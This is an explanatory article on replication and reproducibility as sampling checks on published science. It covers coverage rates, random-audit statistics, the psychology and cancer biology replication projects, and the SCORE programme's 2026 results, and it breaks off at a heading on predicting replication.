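# Replicating a sample of findings as a check on science, and whether it works for papers written by AI

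## What checking a sample of findings can assure

Replication means testing a published scientific claim again with new data. It is one of the main ways science corrects its errors, but researchers replicate only a minority of findings, and these tend to be surprising, important or disputed. Trust in the rest depends on several things, including peer review, the authors' reputation, agreement with other results, and how well the replicated findings held up. Trust of this last kind can be called *sampling assurance*, which is confidence in a whole body of work that comes from checking part of it.

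Since 2024, AI systems have also produced whole research papers, and several groups have audited samples of them. How much such an audit can support trust in the papers outside the sample depends on what a sample can show about any literature, whether people or AI wrote it.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Suppose a paper reports that a tutoring programme raised pupils' test scores. A second researcher can check this in three ways. In a *reproduction*, she runs the original analysis on the original data to see whether she gets the reported number. In a *robustness check*, she tries to answer the same question from the same data with a different but equally reasonable analysis, for instance by changing how she accounts for pupils who dropped out. In a *replication*, she tutors new pupils and tests them. These definitions match those in Western University of Health Sciences' *Can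 Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a 2026 release about a large study of the social sciences.

Other authors use the same words differently. *Do Economists Replicate?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) compares the main sets of definitions in the social sciences. Clemens uses "reproduction" for a check that takes a new sample from the same population, while Hamermesh calls a rerun of the same model on the same data a "pure replication". A reader who sees a percentage without a definition therefore has to find out which check it refers to.

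The three checks also support different conclusions. A successful reproduction confirms that the authors reported their analysis accurately, though the analysis may still be a bad one. A failed reproduction is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because, as Western University of Health Sciences points out, incomplete documentation, a different computing environment or a mistake by the second analyst can all cause it. Replication tests more directly whether the claim is true, but it requires new data.

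Reproduction can be very cheap once authors supply working code. In *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (Li, 2026), high-school students reran the data and code of papers from the journal *Management Science* on secure cloud machines, whose hardware issues a cryptographic proof of which code ran. The average cost was $1.35 to $1.80 per paper, depending on the cloud provider. At that price, a journal could check every paper it accepts instead of a sample. But the proof covers only the step from code to reported output, so it does not show that the code follows the method described in the paper. Li notes that journals' human data editors usually cannot check that either.

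### How much of science anyone repeats

People use "replication rate" for two different quantities. *Coverage* is the share of published findings that anyone has tried to replicate or reproduce. The *success rate* is the share of those attempts that agree with the original result. A field can have a coverage of 1% and a success rate of 90%.

The best-known count of how often research is replicated comes from psychology. *Replications in Psychology Research* (Makel, Plucker and Hegarty, 2012) searched the full publication history of 100 high-impact journals and found the word "replication" in about 1.6% of articles. In a random selection of those articles, 68% were actual replications, which lowered the estimate to 1.07%. Most of the replications agreed with the original study, but significantly fewer did when the two papers had no author in common. *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology*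 counted only direct replications, which follow the original procedure, and found 169 among 84,834 empirical articles (0.2%) from 2010 to 2021. Direct replications became more common over that period, during which a run of failed replications, known as the replication crisis, reduced confidence in the field.

*Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging*, a more recent re-examination, gives a far higher figure. It examined 1,224 psychology articles from before 2012 without searching a database first. Nearly 20% named replication as an aim, reported duplicating earlier methods, or described re-examining earlier findings. Keyword searches of databases miss over 80% of such articles because database records contain so little of the text. The 1% figure is therefore too low as a count of everything psychologists describe as replication. But the 20% figure includes papers that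 reuse an earlier method to study something new, and these test the earlier claim much less rigorously than a deliberate attempt to do so.

Published estimates in economics show the same spread, from 0.1% to 60%, and Ankel-Peters and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differing definitions of replication. The review behind the 60% figure counted a study of a water-saving farm technology in India as a replication of one on fertilizer use among pineapple growers in Ghana, because both dealt with social learning. The 0.1% figure comes from *Replication Studies in Economics* (Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues, 2018), which counted only papers whose main purpose was to test an earlier one and found 130 among 126,505 articles. Ankel-Peters and colleagues propose the term "policing replication" for a paper that directly challenges a particular earlier paper in its title or abstract.

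Most counts don't distinguish the number of papers that are replications from the number of papers that somebody has tried to replicate. Only the second number is coverage in the strict sense. Ten replications of one famous experiment add ten to the first number and one to the second. A few studies measured both. *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2021) did so for a random sample of psychology articles. *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* and its successor for 2015 to 2017, *Reproducible research practices, transparency, and open access data in the biomedical literature*, did so for medicine and biology.

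| Field | Papers that are replications | Papers that a later study tried to replicate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2014–2017 | 10 of 188 | 1 of 183 | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| Biomedicine, earlier sample | 4 of 259 | 8 of 259, at least in part | *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* |
| Biomedicine, 2015–2017 | 5 of 97 | 2 of 97, at least in part | *Reproducible research practices, transparency, and open access data in the biomedical literature* |
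| Economics, policing replications only | 259 of 29,682 (2010–2020) | 1.4% to 2.6% of influential papers | Ankel-Peters and colleagues |

The psychology articles had been published only about three years before the team looked for replications, so some replications may have appeared later. Even so, the strict figure is at most a few percent in all three fields.

The share of studies that get replicated may be even lower in ecology. *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution* found that only 9 of 38,730 papers claimed to replicate a published study, about one in 4,300. Yet ecologists surveyed for *The role of replication studies in ecology* gave a median estimate of 10%. If scientists in other fields overestimate replication by a similar amount, part of their trust in unchecked papers rests on checks that never took place. Some replications also lack independence. In education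 research, Makel and Plucker found 221 replications among 164,589 articles, and the original team had carried out 48% of them, Inside Higher Ed reported.

Researchers do not randomly choose which studies to replicate. *Replication After Collins*, an ethnography of replication projects, repeats an old sociological finding that scientists rarely copy another study's protocol, and do so when they doubt the result. Mueller-Langer and colleagues found that economists are more likely to replicate high-impact articles and articles from leading institutions. Pittelkow, Field and colleagues (2023), in *The process of replication target selection in psychology*, surveyed 121 psychologists who had chosen a study to replicate. Respondents rated the importance of different considerations from 1 to 9. The median rating was 8 for whether earlier work had investigated the finding sufficiently, 7 for both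 practical implications and links to theory, and 4 for citation counts. Many also wrote that they had chosen a study they could feasibly replicate.

Published replications are therefore a poor guide to how many of a literature's findings would replicate. Their success rate is lower when replicators choose doubtful findings and higher when the original team does the replication. Ankel-Peters and colleagues think economists probably publish mostly the replications that fail. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, and adding more replications chosen in the same way would not reveal it.

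### Estimating how much of a literature fails

A random sample avoids that difficulty, and it can be small. If a share *p* of the papers in a literature would fail a check, a randomly picked paper passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such papers all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* pass, a reader can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of *p* that gave this outcome less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining value solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/*n* formula, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication. For example, 100 operations without the complication are compatible with a risk of up to 3%.

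If 59 papers are drawn at random and all pass the check, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate in the literature is below 5%. The size of the literature hardly matters. If exactly 5% of papers are bad, the chance of drawing 59 good ones is 4.4% in a literature of 1,000 papers and 4.8% in a literature of 1,000,000.

Most samples of real papers include some failures, so the usual margin of error applies. If 50 out of 100 sampled papers fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval requires sampling four times as many papers, almost regardless of how many exist in total.

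All this assumes that the sample was chosen at random. If 59 papers were picked for their fame and all proved clean, that would be evidence only about famous papers. It also assumes a known *sampling frame*, the list of papers or claims from which the sample is drawn. Hardwicke and colleagues had a good frame. They used a random-number generator to pick 250 articles from the 224,556 that the Scopus database classed as psychology for those years. Their result applies only to that list, not to articles that Scopus leaves out. Similarly, if a frame contains only papers with shared data, or papers whose authors agreed to take part, the conclusion applies only to those papers. Papers from a common source can also share a fault, so a sample of them can provide less information than the same number of independent papers.

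The last assumption is that the check is reliable. A check's *detection rate* is the probability that it finds a fault that is there. With a detection rate of 50%, the 59 clean papers bound the failure rate at 10% instead of 5%, since half of the bad papers would have passed. False alarms raise the estimate. If 10% of papers are wrong, and a check fails all of those plus one in ten of the sound papers, the observed failure rate is 19%. Replications can produce false alarms because a new study can miss a real effect by chance or because it has too few participants.

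### Finding the false papers

A failure rate below 5% in a literature of a million papers leaves room for 50,000 bad ones, and the clean sample gives no hint of which they are. To correct the record, somebody has to check the bad papers themselves. With targets chosen at random, the expected share of false papers that checkers catch is

coverage × detection rate.

If checkers cover 1% of papers and detect 80% of the false ones they check, they catch 0.8% of all false papers, and the other 99.2% stay in circulation. If 100 papers in a literature of 1,000 are false, checking 100 papers at random finds 8 of the false ones on average. In a literature of a million papers with 100,000 false, the same 100 checks still find 8 on average, and finding the same share as before would take 100,000 checks. The number of checks therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of papers, whereas the number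 needed for estimation can stay the same.

Checkers can do better than this formula by choosing papers well. If the papers they doubt are more likely to be false, they will check a larger share of false papers than of papers in general. Replicating suspicious results is therefore an advantage here, even though it makes the estimate unreliable. It also makes sense to spend more on checking a paper that doctors or governments rely on than one that nobody reads. But the number of papers checked still limits how many false ones can be found. Pittelkow and colleagues describe a single replication project whose candidate list had over 2,000 brain-imaging studies from just ten years, and note that the Dutch research funder could pay for only about 10% of the replication proposals it received.

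Researchers also have to respond when a replication exposes a false result. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* argues for replicating soon after publication, so that later researchers learn of doubts about a false result before they build on it. The evidence so far is discouraging, as Ankel-Peters and colleagues cite three psychology studies that found failed replications do not significantly reduce citations of the original paper.

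### Deterring careless and dishonest work

Checks can also improve papers that nobody checks, if authors take more care because somebody might. This is the deterrent purpose behind the term "policing replication". An author who submits bad work faces an expected penalty of

coverage × detection rate × penalty,

and a purely calculating author will compare it with the gain from publishing. Li works this out for someone who has tampered with the data and code that a journal asks for. Write *q* for coverage times detection rate, *S* for the penalty and *B* for the value of the publication. The author enjoys *B* only if the fraud goes unnoticed, so honesty pays when *qS* ≥ *B*(1 − *q*).

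At a coverage of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, *q* is 0.008 and the penalty must be at least 124 times the value of the publication. At a coverage of 10%, it must be at least 11.5 times that value. Li considers it plausible that detection is too rare under present journal practice, given the shortage of data editors and the exemptions for papers with proprietary data. If output grows tenfold while the number of checks stays the same, coverage falls from 1% to 0.1% and the penalty must rise to about 1,250 times the value of the paper. The calculation also assumes that authors cannot predict which papers will be checked, which is the reason for proposing random audits.

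Very large penalties can also hurt honest authors, because sound work sometimes fails a check. Suppose one sound paper in five fails its replication by chance. If 1% of papers are checked and the penalty for failing is 124 times the value of a publication, an honest author would expect to lose about a quarter of that value. This is a strong reason to reserve heavy penalties for faults that cannot result from bad luck, such as fabricated data.

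Calculation by authors may not be the main problem. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) modelled a community of 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats or even responds to incentives. The laboratories differ in how much effort they put into preventing false positives, which slows down publication, and new laboratories copy the methods of successful ones. Effort collapsed even though every replication was publishable and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the value of the original paper. Fixing replications at 25% or even 50% of all studies slowed the decline but did not stop it.

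Smaldino and McElreath attribute this to luck. In a simpler version of their model, they compared careful laboratories, with a false-positive rate of 5%, with careless ones at 20%. Enough replication made the careful laboratories better off on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection and had the highest payoffs. If the top performers get most of the funding and train most of the students, the next generation learns its methods from these lucky few. Smaldino and McElreath conclude that replication would stop the decline only if scientists repeated every published study several times.

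*The natural selection of good science* (2020) reports a more hopeful result from a later model, in which an outside agency replicates a fixed share of all published studies. Raising that share widens the range of starting points from which a community ends up with good practice. The two models' results may differ because the later one follows the average advantage of a method, while the earlier one gives great weight to the few laboratories at the top. If so, how well checking deters bad work depends on how science distributes rewards as well as on the share of studies checked. In the later model, the range of starting points that lead to good practice also widens when the literature is small relative to the number of laboratories. When each laboratory publishes more, the agency has to replicate a larger share of papers to get the same effect.

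## Replication projects in psychology and cancer biology

Before 2015, the evidence that published findings often fail to replicate was scattered. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show precognition, the ability to sense future events, but independent teams could not replicate them. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*, a 2025 review, recounts that many researchers blamed the freedom psychologists had in designing and analysing their studies. Around the same time another psychologist, Diederik Stapel, admitted to fabricating data. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported that they had replicated only 25% and 11%, respectively, of the findings they tried in cancer research and related fields. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021)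 notes that the companies released very little about which studies had failed or how they had tested them, so outsiders could not judge whether the original or the repeat was at fault.

None of this showed how often ordinary findings fail to replicate. Bem's result drew attention because it was hard to believe, and the companies had picked findings that might lead to new drugs. Two large projects, one in psychology and one in cancer biology, tried to measure that rate by replicating a sample of findings. The psychology project did the most to bring the replication crisis to public attention.

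### The Reproducibility Project: Psychology

The project began in November 2011. It sampled from the 488 articles that three leading journals published in 2008: *Psychological Science*, which covers the whole field, and one journal each of social and cognitive psychology. The Open Science Collaboration, which organised the project, describes the sample as "quasi-random" in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). It first offered volunteer teams the first 20 articles of the year from each journal, and released further batches of ten once the remaining articles became hard to match with teams. Each team picked an article that suited its interests and skills. The limited pool stopped teams from searching a whole year of papers for an easy target, but they could still choose within it.

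By default, each team repeated the last experiment in its article and tested one key result from it. The team asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on the plan, then registered the plan publicly before collecting data. Teams took on 111 of the 158 articles offered. By the deadline, 270 contributors had completed 100 replications, covering 98 articles.

Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. Nearly all of these results were statistically significant, meaning that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have been significant too, but only 35 (36%) were. The average effect, measured as a correlation from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications.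 When asked whether the original effect had replicated, the teams said yes for 39 of the 100 studies.

The Open Science Collaboration regards publication bias as a plausible reason for the smaller effects in the replications. Journals prefer significant results, and a small study usually reaches significance only if chance has exaggerated the effect. The published effects are therefore too large on average, even if every author was honest. The replications avoided this bias because the project reported all of them, whatever the outcome.

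A replication can fail even when the original effect is real, so the 64% failure rate does not mean that 64% of the original findings were false. The teams chose sample sizes that gave them, on average, a 92% chance of detecting effects as large as the published ones. If the true effect is half that size, a study with 92% power has only about a 39% chance of reaching significance. A success rate of 36% is therefore roughly what we would see if every effect were real but half as large as reported. However, the p-values of the 64 non-significant replications were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if the effects did not exist, so many of those effects were probably near zero. The average effect also fell more in the social psychology journal, from 0.29 to 0.07, than in the cognitive one, from 0.47 to 0.27.

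The project's results also give readers some help in judging papers that nobody has checked. Half of the effects from cognitive psychology were significant again, compared with a quarter of those from social psychology. Among original results with a p-value below 0.001, 63% were significant again, compared with 18% of those that had barely passed the threshold (p-values above 0.04). Surprising findings replicated less often. The expertise of the original team made little difference, so an author's reputation seems to be a poorer guide than the strength of the original evidence.

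### The dispute over the psychology estimate

Gilbert, King and colleagues argued in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (March 2016) that the project's data were consistent with very high replicability. They pointed out that many replications had departed from the original studies. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another measured Americans' attitudes towards African-Americans, but its replication used Italian participants. Such differences add error, which will make some replications of true findings fail.

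Gilbert and colleagues estimated how many of the 100 psychology replications should have failed even if every original finding was true. They used data from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories each tried to replicate the same 16 psychology studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the original and counted how many of the others fell within its 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with that result. Only 65.5% did, so by this standard they expected more than 34 of the 100 replications to fail.

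They also argued that a single replication of each study was too weak a test. Many Labs pooled the data from all its laboratories and replicated 85% of its studies. If each laboratory's attempt had counted separately, only 34% of the results would have fallen within the original study's confidence interval. The 34% figure is weaker evidence for their argument than it seems, because it also counts a laboratory that found a much larger effect than the original as a failure.

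Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied for the project in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. They agreed that differences between studies and limited statistical power both lower the success rate, but rejected 65.5% as a benchmark. Random differences should push results up about as often as down, and in Many Labs about half of the misses were too high. In the psychology project, only 5% of replications found an effect clearly larger than the original, and 83% found a smaller one. Many Labs had also used a small, hand-picked set of studies. A similar project, Many Labs 3, replicated only 30% of its studies despite very large pooled samples.

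The two sides also disagreed about how often a replication should agree with the original study if they differ only by sampling error. Gilbert and colleagues had said that 95% of replications of true effects should fall within the original confidence interval. This would hold only if the replication had no sampling error. With two studies of equal size, the figure is about 83%. The project's own measure was whether the replication's interval contained the original effect. For the 73 studies where the project could calculate an expected rate, that rate was 78.5% and the actual rate was 41%. Across all 95 studies it could assess this way, the actual rate was 47%. Lakens (2016), a psychologist who writes on statistics, thought the project should probably not have used such a measure, because it has no reliable benchmark and is easy to misread.

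Differences between studies could explain why so many replications found smaller effects if they systematically weakened those effects. Gilbert and colleagues tested this using the original authors' opinions of the replication plans. Replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan and 15.4% of the time when they had not. Anderson and colleagues responded that this gap could also arise because authors with less confidence in their finding may have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. Eighteen of the authors counted as not endorsing had never responded. The original authors had recommended or accepted three of the six departures that Gilbert and colleagues used as examples, and the Italian replication had succeeded. The project had also found almost no correlation between a replication's success and its rated similarity to the original.

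But Gilbert, King and colleagues objected in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* that the replicators had supplied those ratings themselves. In one original study, white Stanford students watched a video in which a fellow student made offensive remarks about affirmative action, and the researchers recorded how long they looked at a Black student in the discussion. The replicators showed the same video to students in Amsterdam, found no effect, and rated their study "virtually identical" to the original. They later repeated it at a college in Massachusetts, with the references to Stanford removed, and came close to the original result, but the project's total included only the Amsterdam failure.

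Gilbert and colleagues were right that some replications failed because they were poor copies of the original studies, and that the 36% figure does not measure the share of findings that are true. Their stronger claim, that the data offer no evidence of a crisis, is hard to maintain. Even the endorsed replications succeeded only 59.7% of the time, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 70.9%, is below the 78.5% expected from sampling error alone. Random differences between studies also cannot explain why effect sizes fell. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and that neither was yet warranted.

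Later work supports this caution. Errington, Mathur and colleagues cite a pool of 307 psychology replications, including some that many laboratories ran jointly. Of these, 64% were significant in the original direction, and effects were 68% as large as the originals. The success rate in psychology evidently depends heavily on which studies are sampled and how thoroughly replicators test them. SCORE, a later project with a stratified sample, provides newer estimates for the social sciences.

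### The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology

The cancer project started in 2013 as a collaboration between the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, and Science Exchange, a marketplace for laboratory services. It dealt with preclinical research, which uses cells and animals and comes before trials in patients. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (Errington, Iorns and colleagues, 2014) describes the plan to repeat selected experiments from 50 papers published between 2010 and 2012. The team chose the papers with the most citations and readers in each year, so the results apply only to prominent work. After a few replacements, the sample contained 53 papers, 35 of them from *Nature* and its sister journals. The team picked 193 experiments that supported the papers' main conclusions and hired university facilities and contract laboratories to repeat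 them. The journal *eLife* reviewed each protocol before the work began, and asked reviewers of the finished study to disregard whether the replication had succeeded.

The laboratories completed about a quarter of the experiments. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, give the numbers remaining at each stage:

| Stage | Experiments | Papers |
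|---|---|---|
| Selected for replication | 193 | 53 |
| Protocol submitted to *eLife* | 97 | 32 |
| Protocol accepted | 87 | 29 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 | 29 |
| Replication completed | 50 | 23 |

Most of the losses came before any laboratory work. The team dropped 83 experiments after corresponding with the original authors. To decide how many animals or samples a replication needed, the team had to know the size of the original effect, but the data were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments, and for 131 the authors shared nothing when asked. No experiment was described in enough detail to repeat without asking questions. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of experiments, and for 32% they did not reply or gave no help.

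The team also had trouble getting materials. It requested cell lines, antibodies or other key items for 136 experiments, and authors agreed to share for 94 of them. Even then, the items did not always arrive. In one case the legal paperwork for a piece of DNA went on for over a year, and the team eventually made its own copy.

Of the 76 experiments that started in the laboratory, 51 needed changes to the reviewed protocol, and the laboratories made all the necessary changes for only 21. One replication required at least 80% of a batch of tumour cells to carry an inserted gene before the cells went into mice. The laboratory tried new cells and followed the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80%, so the original claim remained untested. When a protocol does not work, the original result may be wrong, or the paper may have left out an important step.

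Costs rose as the problems accumulated. The Center for Open Science's *Reproducibility Project* page lists a grant of $1.3 million. Grens reported in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that the team had budgeted $25,000 per paper and cut its target from 50 papers to 37 when the estimate approached $40,000. The team also abandoned some workable early-stage experiments to pay for others that were further along. Replication experiments eventually cost $1,524,640, not counting administration, or $52,574 for each of the 29 papers that reached the laboratory. The average study took 197 weeks from when the paper was selected to when the results were accepted. Li's reruns of published code showed that reproduction is far cheaper.

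The 50 completed experiments tested 158 separate effects, because one experiment could measure several outcomes, such as tumour size and survival. Errington, Mathur and colleagues found that the median positive effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the originals. Among 97 positive effects with numerical results, 43% were significant again in the same direction, compared with the 87% they would expect if the replications were consistent with the originals. Another 7% were significant in the opposite direction. On a combined standard that required success on at least three of five measures, 40% of positive effects replicated, as did 80% of the 15 null effects, where the original paper had reported no effect. The overall rate was 46%.

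The 97 positive effects came from only 19 papers, and effects from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, which makes these figures less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 43% runs from 25% to 62%, whereas 97 independent effects would have given an interval from about 33% to 53%.

### Papers that drop out of the sample

In both projects, the final sample differed from the starting list. In psychology, no team claimed 47 of the 158 available articles, many of which needed macaques, people with autism, eye trackers or brain scanners. Another 13 replications began but missed the deadline, mostly because teams ran out of time or resources. The completed sample therefore leans towards studies that are cheap and easy to run. The cancer biology sample leans towards papers whose authors replied to emails, and towards experiments that worked in a new laboratory.

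It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that psychology teams had chosen findings they expected to fail. People who traded bets on the replications could partly predict the outcomes from short descriptions, so the teams probably could too. Cancer researchers with fragile results may have been less willing to help, which would make the completed replications look better than the missing ones would have. But sound experiments may also have dropped out because they required rare skills or materials.

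Gilbert and colleagues overstated the dropout in psychology. They wrote that selection rules had excluded 77% of the articles in the frame and that teams had left 18% of replications unfinished. The project's original paper shows that 68% of articles were never offered to teams, apparently mostly because they were published later in the year than the batches the project released, and that 12% of replications were unfinished. A team's decision to avoid an article may well be related to whether its findings are true, but the month it was published probably has little to do with that.

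The missing studies could change the success rates substantially. Suppose that 46% of the 50 completed cancer experiments, or 23, succeeded. If all 143 missing experiments would have failed, the success rate for the original 193 would be 12%. If all of them would have succeeded, it would be 86%. In psychology, where teams replicated 98 of the 158 available articles, the same calculation gives a range from about 22% to 60%. The true rates are unlikely to lie at either extreme, but the replications alone don't show where in these ranges they fall, and a larger sample with the same dropout rate would not narrow the ranges.

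Some missing cases are informative, because if authors cannot or will not supply the data behind a published result, other scientists have less reason to rely on it, even though it may be true. An audit can report such papers as a separate category, neither passed nor failed, with the reason for each. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (2021) does this in unusual detail for the cancer project. It covers all 11 papers whose accepted protocols the laboratories did not finish. Work on four stopped before producing any outcome, two had incomplete outcomes, and five had some experiments completed.

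## SCORE: a stratified sample of the social sciences

Unlike the psychology and cancer projects, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) began with a random sample of ten years of social science research. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the programme, which started in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers. *Nature* published its three main papers in April 2026.

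*Replication Markets* (2020), a paper by one of the SCORE teams, explains that the Defense Department uses social science to make plans and guide investments. The New York Times (2026) reported that Adam Russell, the DARPA manager behind the idea, wanted a kind of credit score for published findings, so that officials could tell which ones to base a policy on. Measuring replicability was not DARPA's main aim, but the scores had to be tested against real outcomes, which the replications supplied.

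### Which papers could enter the sample

SCORE drew its sample from papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. To stratify the sample, the team grouped the papers by journal and date and drew at random from each group, so that chance could not leave any group badly over- or under-represented.

The team drew 3,900 papers. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the sampling and the replications, mistakenly lists "3,900 claims evaluated" on its programme page. Its press release, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), refers to claims from 3,900 papers, and the replication study also counts 3,900 papers. The number of claims must be higher, since the team extracted every statistical claim from 200 of the papers and found 3,066.

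SCORE sampled from only part of the social sciences. It used relatively prominent journals, and a paper qualified for replication only if it reported a positive result, backed by a statistical test on data about people or their organisations.

### Reproducing the original analyses

In the reproduction study, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 papers and looked for the data behind each one, first in the paper and online repositories and then by asking its authors. They obtained data for 146 papers (24.3%), and both data and code for 122. Political scientists shared data for 54% of papers, economists for 39% and education researchers for 3%.

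Analysts tested 145 papers, including some whose authors had shared nothing but whose data the team could rebuild from public sources such as a census. A result counted as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the paper, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05.

| What the analysts had | Papers | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
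|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 88.1% | 75.0% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 72.9% | 43.2% |
| Data rebuilt from public sources | 39.7 | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| All | 145 | 72.1% | 52.6% |

The fractions arise because some papers had several claims, which could fall into different rows. The figures come from the accepted manuscript. The Center for Open Science gives slightly higher figures for the published version, 74% and 54% of 143 papers.

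Without code, the analysts had to work from the paper's description, and when they rebuilt the data, they also had to infer how the authors had prepared it. The low rates in the lower rows therefore do not show that authors who kept their code private made more mistakes.

The larger uncertainty comes from the papers nobody could test. The 104.5 papers that reproduced at least approximately are 17% of the 600 sampled, so the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the untested papers would have reproduced, to 93%, if all of them would have. Miske and colleagues found higher reproducibility in journals that required data sharing, so the tested papers may well be more reproducible than the rest.

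Even a correct calculation can depend on one analyst's choices. In the robustness study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many co-authors (2026) took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave each claim, with its data, to at least five analysts. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the estimated effects were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

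All the analysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80. These rates are probably too high, because Aczel and colleagues left out papers whose data they could not get or whose original results they had failed to reproduce.

### Replicating claims with new data

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Each team wrote a plan, got comments on it from independent reviewers and from an original author if one was willing, and registered it before starting. The teams collected new data for 98 papers and found existing data that the original authors had not used for the other 66.

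Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result in the original direction. When each paper counts equally, the rate is 49.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. The claim-level rate is higher because papers with many tested claims did better than average. Paper-level rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 education papers were tested, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

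The replications were large enough that the median one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the published one. But the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A study with a 99.6% chance of detecting the published effect has only about a 45% chance of detecting one 40% as large. So, as in the psychology project, the success rate could be near one half even if every effect were real but much smaller than reported.

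In 9.7% of papers, the replication was significant in the opposite direction, which counts against that charitable reading. This should almost never happen if the true effect runs in the direction the original paper reported, and only 2.5% of the time if there is no effect. Some findings apparently reverse in new data, perhaps because the people or the period differ.

The sample also stopped being random before the replications began. Of the 3,900 papers, 1,500 were eligible for replication, and the organisers had to find teams with the skills and money to replicate them. Tyner and colleagues acknowledge that "random sampling is lost" at this step. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. The success rate for all 1,500 could be anywhere from 5%, if all the remaining papers would have failed, to 94%, if they would all have succeeded.

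There is a little evidence that the loss of papers did not matter much. In the programme's first phase, teams completed replications for 139 of 600 eligible papers, and in the second for only 25 of 900. The success rate was 49.5% in the first phase and 48.0% in the second, and it might have changed more if the papers that were easiest to replicate differed greatly from the rest. But with only 25 papers in the second phase, a true difference of 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

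### Thirteen measures of success

Tyner and colleagues judged the same replications by twelve other measures. The share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the measures, with a median of 49.3%. Part of this spread arises because some measures could not be applied to every paper, but most of it is because the measures test for different things.

Suppose an original study with 206 participants finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 participants finds 0.10. These are the median sample sizes and effects in SCORE. The table shows how this invented pair scores on seven of the measures, and the share of real papers that succeeded on each.

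| Measure | The replication succeeds if | Example | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the two studies pooled together show a significant effect | Pass | 74.8% |
| Small telescopes | its effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | Pass | 69.3% |
| Prediction interval | its effect is within the range that sampling error in both studies allows | Pass | 51.2% |
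| Statistical significance | its effect is significant in the original direction | Pass | 49.3% |
| Original confidence interval | its effect is inside the original study's 95% interval | Fail | 38.6% |
| Bayes factor | its data are over ten times likelier if there is an effect than if there is none | Fail | 35.5% |
| Replication confidence interval | the original effect is inside the replication's 95% interval | Fail | 28.6% |

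The example passes tests of whether there is any effect, unless they demand very strong evidence. It fails tests of whether the original effect size was right if they ignore the sampling error in one of the two studies. A larger replication, with 5,000 participants and the same correlation of 0.10, would instead pass on the Bayes factor and fail on the prediction interval.

Meta-analysis gives the highest rate because it pools the original result with the replication, so the original counts as evidence for itself. If the replication in the example had only 206 participants and found a correlation of zero, the pooled result would still be significant. Tyner and colleagues suggest that such measures may be useful only where it is safe to assume there is no publication bias. That is hard to assume of journals in which about 90% of reported results are significant.

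A pass mark such as "at least half of findings must replicate" therefore means little unless the measure is specified. By that rule, the social sciences would pass on five of the thirteen measures. Anyone setting a pass mark has to choose the measure before seeing the results, then work out what replication rate it would give if every original finding were correct. An interval measure makes sense for a drug dose, where the size of the effect matters, while significance in a large replication is more relevant to a claim that some influence on voters exists at all.

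### Predicting which claims will replicate

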